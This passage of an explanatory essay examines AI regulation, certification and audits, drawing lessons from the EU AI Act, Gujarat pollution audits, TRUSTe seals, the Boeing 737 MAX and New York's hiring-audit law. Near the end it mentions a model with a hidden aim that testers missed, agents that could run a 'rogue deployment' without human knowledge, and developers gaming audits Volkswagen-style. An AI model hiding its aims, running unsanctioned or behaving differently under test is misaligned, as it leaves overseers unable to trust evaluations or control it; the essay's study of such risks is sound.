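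The first reply is better, but it depends on whether maps help doctors. Hospitals could test this by giving the map to a random half of their radiologists and counting how many diseases each half missed. An explanation would then have to pass the same kind of test as the device itself, and until it does, Ghassemi and colleagues are right to put measured performance first.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

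EU officials expect trust to increase the use of AI. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding back wider uptake. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan, and systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The company that develops a high-risk system (the "provider") has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets these requirements. Afterwards,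 the provider signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product complies with its rules.

Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, including those for hiring and lending. Some biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces, need an outside assessor called a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied official standards. AI systems in regulated products follow the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too. EU lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", reasoning that existing certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different.

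Self-assessment can still make developers more careful, because they have to document their tests and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. But a careless developer is likely to assess its own work carelessly, and many bad systems could pass if authorities seldom inspect the records. The CE mark also looks almost the same whether or not a notified body took part. If one did, its identification number appears next to the mark, but few job applicants would know to look for it.

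The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions that rely on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU data protection law already contains a similar right. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that giving the customer a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

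The mortgage bank could already provide this kind of explanation by telling the applicant that with typical debt the model would have put the risk at 5 percent instead of 12. EU law thus requires more than US law, under which the notice can just name the factor, but neither requires an account of the computations inside the model. The larger difference is that, once the high-risk rules apply, a provider of credit-scoring AI in the EU will have to assess and document its system before selling it, whereas no US regulator has to authorise a lender's model in advance.

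The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley reports took effect on 27 July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The official reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the standards and support that clarify the rules need to be ready first. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law bans some additional uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

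No provider has therefore had to complete a conformity assessment under the high-risk rules yet, so nobody knows whether the assessments will lead people to trust or use AI more. Until December 2027, a company can truthfully advertise that its hiring system complies with the AI Act without having done any of the testing the Act will later require. The delay also suggests that lawmakers thought unclear rules were, for now, a bigger problem for companies than the lack of an assessment that might reassure the public.

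### Whether permission leads to use

FDA authorisation gives doctors access to an AI device, but many devices seem to get little use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) counts claims for these devices in US billing records from 2018 to 2023. The FDA had authorised more than 500 devices by then, but only those for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease had more than 10,000 claims. Use was much more likely in areas that were wealthy, urban or home to an academic medical centre.

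These records miss a lot, because a hospital that pays for radiology software from its general budget may never bill an insurer for it. The FDA's list has also roughly tripled since then. The geographical pattern is still informative, because the same authorisation applied across the country and so can't explain why wealthy areas used the devices more. Money and technical staff are likely explanations, although doctors at academic centres may also trust AI more. If payment is the obstacle, a hospital could be convinced that a device works and still not buy it.

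Fear of being sued could also discourage doctors from using AI, since they may be held responsible for following a wrong recommendation or ignoring a right one. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) argue in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that companies should accept liability when their systems make diagnoses without a doctor. This would reduce the doctor's risk. It would also give the company a reason to test carefully, like the earlier suggestion that the ward system's vendor pay for every patient the system misses.

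People also use AI for medical advice without any regulator having authorised it for that use. A fifth of American adults get medical advice from chatbots, though the FDA's list of authorised AI devices contains none built on generative AI. Authorisation mainly affects what companies may sell as a medical device and what hospitals are willing to buy, and affects what patients do at home much less.

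In lending, the main obstacle to using complex models may be the cost of complying with the law. Suppose a complex model would save a bank $2 million a year in bad loans compared with a scorecard, but checking that its stated reasons are accurate would cost $3 million a year. The bank will keep the scorecard, even if it trusts the complex model. Interpretability research could change that decision by making accurate reasons cheaper to produce. This is a narrower benefit than removing a legal barrier, and simpler methods that only compare inputs with outputs might provide it first.

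## Audits, seals and disclosures in other industries

Governments and consumers relied on audits, seals and certificates long before anyone audited an AI system, so other industries offer better evidence about when such checks work. Economists have also worked out how a check can mislead people even when nobody lies about the result.

### When the developer designs the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can sway a perfect reasoner just by choosing what evidence to collect. In their example, a prosecutor decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. An AI developer who designs a safety test and reports the result to a regulator is in the same position.

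Suppose 300 of every 1,000 AI systems are safe, nobody knows which ones, and the regulator approves any system that is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The regulator would reject every system without a test and approve only the 300 safe ones with a perfect test. The developer gets more systems approved with a test that all the safe systems and three in seven of the unsafe ones pass. Then 300 safe systems and 300 unsafe ones pass. The regulator knows how lenient the test is, correctly concludes that a system that passes has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and approves all 600.

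This test doesn't increase the number of correct decisions the regulator makes. Rejecting every system without testing would have been correct for the 700 unsafe ones. With the test, the regulator also makes 700 correct decisions, approving 300 safe systems and rejecting 400 unsafe ones.

A higher threshold for approval would help. If a share *s* of systems is safe and the regulator requires a confidence of *t*, the developer can win approval for at most a share *s*/*t* of them. At 95.2 percent, the confidence the hospital needed in the earlier example, this is 31.5 percent, or 315 systems, of which 15 are unsafe. The regulator would be right about 985 of the 1,000 systems. But it would have to commit to the threshold in advance, perhaps through legislation. Otherwise the developer could offer a test that gives 60 percent confidence, and a regulator for whom 50 percent is really enough would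 be tempted to approve.

The developer tests its systems only because the regulator rejects untested ones. If the regulator approved untested systems by default, the developer could gain nothing from a test and might be harmed by one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the developer can't hide or distort a result, and that the regulator knows how many unsafe systems would pass. For advanced AI models, nobody knows that number. A developer who privately runs ten tests and publishes only the best result can mislead a regulator further if the regulator doesn't know about the other nine. On the other hand, the developer in this example cares only about approval, whereas a real one has a reputation to lose and may have to pay for accidents.

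### What certifiers choose to reveal

Independent certifiers may not solve this problem, because they have interests too. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that under certain conditions a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

An invented example shows why. Suppose three kinds of product are equally common and worth €20, €60 and €100, but buyers can't tell them apart. The certifier gives a certificate to anyone who pays, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is the worst kind. A certified product then sells for the average, €60, and an uncertified one for €20. Every maker will therefore pay up to €40 for an uninformative certificate, and the certifier earns up to €120 from one product of each kind. If it revealed each product's exact value and charged every maker the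 same fee, it could earn at most €80, either €40 from each of the two better makers or €80 from the best one.

This depends on buyers being suspicious of products without a certificate. Pfeuffer's participants treated unlabelled products as average. Buyers who do that would pay no more for a product with an uninformative certificate, so certifiers would have to reveal something to attract any customers.

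Voluntary labels tend to leave out detail. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's exact energy use and expected cost. This may have an innocent explanation, since makers of mediocre products might accept a pass mark but refuse to display an exact score.

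Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But this only works if buyers know which certifiers are more informative. If buyers can't tell, certifiers may compete for the makers' business by being lenient.

### Regulators that users can tell apart

The regulator in the first example wants to decide correctly, but the regulators in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) might prefer to save money. In the paper's model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers build it safely or cut corners, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. People in each group tend to copy whoever is doing better.

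The table gives the payoffs when a user adopts the system, using numbers from simulations in which enforcement is cheap. The symbol ε stands for the fraction of the benefit that a user still gets from an unsafe system. It is negative if the system does more harm than good.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
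| Safe | Neglects | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Neglects | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose 0.5, and everyone else gets nothing.

Whatever the developer does, the regulator is better off not enforcing the rules. Developers are then better off cutting corners, which gives them a payoff of 4 instead of 3.5. Larger fines don't change this because regulators don't impose them. Users adopt the unsafe systems if those are still better than nothing, and otherwise don't adopt AI.

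Governments could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this incentive weakens as developers become safer. If a regulator gains 1.5 for each unsafe developer it catches, after subtracting the cost of punishment, enforcement is worthwhile for the regulator only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators relax enforcement and unsafe development returns. In some of the simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

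A better solution in the model is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A negligent regulator then gets nothing instead of 4, while one that enforces the rules on safe developers still gets 3.5. Even if some users adopt regardless, the same payoffs imply that enforcement is worthwhile when more than an eighth of users consider its reputation, or more than a quarter if every developer is unsafe and needs punishing. But at an enforcement cost of 5, which Alalawi and colleagues also tried, an enforcing regulator loses money even if every user adopts.

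The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that careful users can tell which regulators do their job, an assumption the seal experiments didn't test. It also assumes that regulators' income depends on adoption, which is more realistic for a private audit firm than for a government agency with a fixed budget. Still, the careful eighth of users need not be ordinary consumers. Hospital groups and insurers could investigate a certifier's record, and everyone else would benefit.

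### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits to the state regulator since 1996. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But many factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

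In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different audit system for two years. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

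Under the old system, 29 percent of readings were false passes, meaning the auditor reported pollution within the legal limit when the repeat reading was above it. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better choice of auditors.

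The old audits were close to worthless for some pollutants. In a summary of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7 percent of factories above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. So at least 88 percent of violators passed. Learning that a factory had passed could raise someone's confidence that it was clean from 41 percent to at most 44.

But the regulator rightly distrusted the old audits. It told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the auditors and factories agreed. Officials reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. A consumer seal based on the same audits could have done more damage, because shoppers would not have known that the audits were unreliable.

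Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group explain part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

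The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories improved. When the regulator acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when it acted on readings less than one and a half times the limit, so slightly dirty factories had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even when audits were accurate.

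Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell which one mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Who should pay the auditor

The obvious lesson from Gujarat is that companies shouldn't pay their own auditors. A study of credit ratings, cited by Duflo and colleagues, offers some support. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the first agency were pleasing its clients.

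Having the buyer pay creates other problems. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification is more informative when the seller buys it. Buyers can then infer that a seller without a certificate has something to hide, whereas they can infer nothing about the product from a missing certificate if they have to order it themselves. A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from keeping the market confusing, since buyers who understood the products wouldn't need a certificate.

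These findings are compatible, because Stahl and Strausz study who requests a certificate, while the problem in Gujarat was that factories could choose the auditor and pay for a favourable report. A developer can pay for an audit without having that power. For example, a regulator could charge all AI developers a levy, put the money in a fund, and assign the auditors itself.

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. The Gujarat reform therefore provides strong evidence from one place but is not yet common practice. They measured its effects for only two years, and they warn that the people who repeat the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

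### A privacy seal that marked worse websites

In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular websites. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

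| Websites | Number rated | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The seal went to about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so *p* − *u*, as defined earlier, was negative. A test that every site passes would have been better, because *p* − *u* would have been zero. Anyone who trusted a site more because of TRUSTe's seal would have ended up trusting bad sites more than good ones, on average.

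Edelman explains this by adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. A well-known shop may not need a seal, but a site that bundles spyware with free screensavers has a lot to gain from one. Good companies founded TRUSTe, and none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. The untrustworthy share reached 1.8 percent by January 2000 and 3.4 percent by January 2006. Edelman suggests that consumers learn slowly, so early members' good behaviour gave later ones a reputation they hadn't earned. He judged past members by their recent behaviour, though, so this history is less certain than the main comparison.

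TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It also said one of the four bad sites Edelman named was on its customer list by mistake and had never displayed the seal. The objection about privacy is fair, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or forbid unwanted software. But people who see a "trust" seal probably assume it covers spyware. Harsh ratings alone wouldn't explain why sites with the seal did worse than sites without it, since SiteAdvisor rated both groups. Complex sites might fail its tests more often, but the difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

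BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and Edelman credits this for its better results, but the evidence is weak. Three of its sites were untrustworthy, when about seven would be expected if the seal were unrelated to trustworthiness, and this difference could be due to chance. In his check on sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate suggests that BBBOnLine sites were less likely to be trustworthy than others. The scheme was also slow and small, and it stopped taking new applicants.

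The FTC (2015) approved a final order against TRUSTe, which it had accused of skipping promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

Paid placement can mislead people in a similar way, even without a seal. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) repeated the main finding and added that search engines' advertisements tended to be less safe than their ordinary results.

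### The Boeing 737 MAX

Government certification can also fail, especially if the maker does part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two.

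The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs meet its requirements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. AirInsight quotes its finding that several of these employees failed to disclose important information to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

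Boeing also kept a test result to itself. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating by mistake, a situation the pilot called "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example excludes this case, in which the party seeking approval sees a bad result and withholds it.

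Taking the work back from Boeing might not have been enough. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), and FAA employees said in a survey that they thought management cared more about helping the industry. Even an inspector who does every check honestly can miss a fatal flaw when relying on the manufacturer to say which parts are dangerous. Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the scrutiny it received.

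Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. Good Morning America reported that the head of the FAA told Congress the system was "not broken" but conceded that it could improve. The two crashes alone can't show whether delegating work to manufacturers makes flying more dangerous overall. Commercial flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, while the FAA was delegating that work, and Boeing's engineers knew things about the plane that few officials could have found out on their own.

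Other countries' aviation authorities had usually relied heavily on the FAA's judgement, but they trusted it less once they saw that it had certified an unsafe plane. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did, and European officials carried out their own review before allowing it to fly again. Warranted trust should fall in response to such evidence, but theirs fell only after 346 deaths, because before the crashes they could see nothing that distinguished this certificate from a good one.

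### How much of this carries over to AI

For ordinary AI products such as the ward warning system, regulators could fairly easily copy Gujarat's method of choosing and paying auditors, but this would be harder for the most powerful models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations have the staff and computers to test an advanced model, and some of those have business ties to its developer. Complicated systems also take time to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would save money but give auditors more time to grow close to the company.

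Repeating a random sample of an auditor's tests works best when the tests have right answers. A second team could run the ward system on the same patients' records and check whether the error rate was the same. The developer would have to keep the exact version the auditor tested. Repeating tests is much less useful for finding hidden abilities or aims, because both teams could miss them.

This also weakens the deterrent. If an auditor can gain €100,000 by passing a bad system and has a 20 percent chance of facing a repeat test, the penalty must exceed €500,000 to deter them, assuming the repeat test always exposes a false pass. If it exposes only one false pass in ten, the penalty must exceed €5 million, which might bankrupt a small audit firm or frighten honest firms out of the business.

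AI regulators could test auditors in a way that pollution inspectors mostly can't. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to check on a monitor by secretly changing what it monitors and seeing whether it reports the change. Testing a pollution auditor this way could require deliberately polluting a river, but an AI regulator could plant a flaw in a copy of a model and send it to an auditor along with normal ones. This would expose careless auditors even where nobody knows what flaws real models have. Interpretability research suggests that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so passing the test would show that an auditor was diligent, but not necessarily skilled enough to find natural flaws.

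Making companies disclose unfavourable tests should carry over well to AI. A regulator could require developers to register each safety test before running it and then report every result. Alalawi and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators publish their planned experiments in advance. Developers could still avoid a bad result by never running the test, so the regulator would also need the power to order tests. It would also need to decide for itself which parts of a system matter most.

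Any voluntary AI seal that relies on companies' descriptions of themselves risks adverse selection. The problem could be worse than it was for websites, because people notice junk mail more easily than a biased hiring decision. Compulsory audits avoid this problem because companies don't choose whether to take part, but they change behaviour only if the results have consequences, as the slightly dirty factories in Gujarat showed.

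Learning from failures probably transfers least well to AI. Everyone hears about a plane crash, and investigators can usually establish the cause. Many AI failures are small, scattered or disputed, so a negligent certifier could keep its reputation for years. The careful users in Alalawi and colleagues' model would have no evidence for judging certifiers unless somebody collected incident reports and matched them to the certifier that had passed each system.

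### Candour about vaccines

All of this assumes that more honest information is good for trust, but it may not be good for adoption. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested this in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. The experiments compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described either its good features or its drawbacks.

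Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase willingness either, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they got vaccinated, and it couldn't track how trust builds up over years of honest messages. Still, the result is a problem for the argument that trust speeds up adoption, since openness raised trust but lowered willingness to be vaccinated.

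People can trust an authority more because it admits a vaccine's drawbacks, and trust the vaccine less because they now know about them. Both changes can be reasonable. Similarly, a vendor that told hospitals its warning system misses two of every 20 patients who get worse might earn their respect but lose some sales. If the hospitals had assumed the system missed nobody, those sales would be lost because the hospitals had corrected their overtrust.

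An organization that earns trust now may benefit from it later. A health authority will need people to believe it in the next epidemic, when it may have to make urgent recommendations. An AI developer may likewise need customers to believe it when it says that a new model is safe or that they should stop using an old one. But a developer that needs revenue this year may not be willing to wait, particularly if its competitors publish only their successes. A regulator could reduce the disadvantage of publishing failures by requiring all developers to report the same failure rates, measured in the same way.

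## AI audits and company disclosures in practice

Much of what the public knows about the safety of advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. Critics call some of the companies' safety work "safety theatre". Even if everyone involved is honest, such work can leave people worse off than if nobody had done it, because it may lead them to relax without reducing the risk much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ward warning system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and nurses catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. An audit leads the vendor to fix 10 of the errors. But the nurses have heard that the system passed, so they check it less carefully and catch only 70 percent of the remaining 90. Now 27 errors get through, and more patients come to harm even though the audit was honest and the system improved. The vendor also has less reason to fix the other errors, because it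 already has the hospital's approval.

To prove that safety work is theatre, a critic has to show both that it did little to reduce the risk and that it made somebody less careful. Evidence for the second is much harder to find.

### What the critics would have to prove

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that interpretability gives people a false sense of control. Segerie recalls spending five hours on a paper about the mechanisms inside language models and coming away with an inflated sense of understanding. Segerie also cites research suggesting that most methods for highlighting which parts of an image influenced a model are misleading, and suspects that some safety research exists to make big companies' work on more capable AI look legitimate.

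The research on highlighting shows that explanations can be wrong. Segerie would need to identify a decision somebody made because of an explanation, such as a company approving a release or dropping a safeguard, to show that explanations create a false sense of control. The essay presents its second charge, that safety research legitimises capability research, as a feeling. Segerie would need evidence that safety research won a company permission or support it would otherwise have lacked.

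Segerie admits to overstating some claims in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* to start a discussion, and later wrote in the comments that some of them are now incorrect, mainly because of progress with sparse autoencoders and related methods. Another commenter argued that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability. If so, abandoning it to avoid false confidence would leave people relying on weaker tests. Anthropic's interpretability team has publicly admitted the limits of its tools, which would be surprising if the purpose of the research were to reassure people.

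Legal scholars and computer scientists make a similar charge against audits. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn that audits meant to hold companies and public agencies accountable for the harm their algorithms do can instead lend credibility to inadequate systems, a problem known as audit-washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that the auditing standard can itself be at fault, because an auditor can comply with a loosely written standard without achieving its purpose.

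Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think that internal audits easily become safetywashing. They prefer external audits, but only if the standards are credible, and they say industry-led audits undermine other efforts. *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further and calls today's fairness audits "legitimation theater", pointing out that algorithms still do harm despite the auditing. But to tell whether the audits help, we would need to know how much harm there would have been without them.

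Proving audit-washing would require finding an inadequate system that passed an audit and someone who relied on the system because it passed. Researchers have looked for such systems in New York City.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

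The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

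The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found early news coverage saying that companies had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Readers of that coverage would have assumed the law did much more than it does.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other considerations. Two employers could therefore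 use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets these conditions.

When an outsider can't find an employer's audit, the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have got a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Hiding a bad result can make financial sense because the maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

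The published results are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But suppose 200 employers use these tools and half get bad results. If 20 of the 100 with good results publish them and only one of the 100 with bad results does, about 95 percent of the published audits will show good results.

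Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no central register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes AI, but the law wouldn't cover all of it.

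They also found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once missing data are counted. For example, suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants didn't give their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.74. The rules allow an auditor to leave these applicants out and report 0.84, which is above the threshold.

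The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. A company can have more than one, so this doesn't mean 17 companies broke the law.

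The city also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The agency had received very few complaints and had not investigated why.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, report that the agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

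This record partly supports the charge of theatre. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, and the comptroller showed that an employer with a poor audit had little to fear. But there is much less evidence that the audits reassured anyone. Researchers struggled to find the reports, so the reports could hardly have misled job seekers. Journalists and politicians are more likely to have thought that the city had dealt with the problem, but nobody has measured this.

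The law's publication requirement let outsiders discover how weak the audits were. A better law could make every large employer declare whether it uses hiring software and put all audits in a central register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend. When an employer had no audit in the register, researchers would then know whether it used hiring software.

### Who tests advanced models

Outsiders who test the most advanced models usually need the developer's cooperation. These testers include government institutes in the US and the UK and a few specialised organisations, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of access a tester can have and how common each was at the start of 2026.

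| Access | What the tester can use | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the tester's inputs | Usual |
| Grey-box | Also some of its workings, such as its chain of thought | Limited pilots |
| White-box | Also its weights and all of its internal activity | Very rare |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, company documents or versions without safeguards | Very limited |

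Most outside testers could therefore only talk to the model, like the team in the auditing game that never found its model's hidden aim. Developers also rarely gave them access more than a few weeks before a release, and sometimes updated the model during the test, which made earlier results invalid. When their computers were busy, some developers switched to a weaker version of the model without telling the testers.

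Testers depend on developers' goodwill for this access and sometimes for money. The terms are usually set in confidential contracts, and a developer can influence what a tester examines, when the results come out and what the tester may publish. System cards sometimes don't say who did the testing. Google DeepMind's reports, for example, often mention outside testers without naming them, so readers can't ask them what they found. If a tester publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it found no problems or wasn't allowed to describe them.

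Audits can still produce unflattering results when companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared models and non-public information about how they used AI agents internally. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A company that wanted only reassurance would have had good reason not to take part.

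### Disclosure laws and proposals for stricter audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. They require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. According to Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended AI behaviour. Neither covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers in part.

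A published plan tells the public what a company has promised, but somebody still has to check whether the company does it. Brundage and colleagues describe participation in outside assessment as voluntary. In an interview about weaknesses in the two state laws, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold cars that recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. A developer could similarly deceive its auditors, for example by giving them a safer version of a model than the one its customers use.

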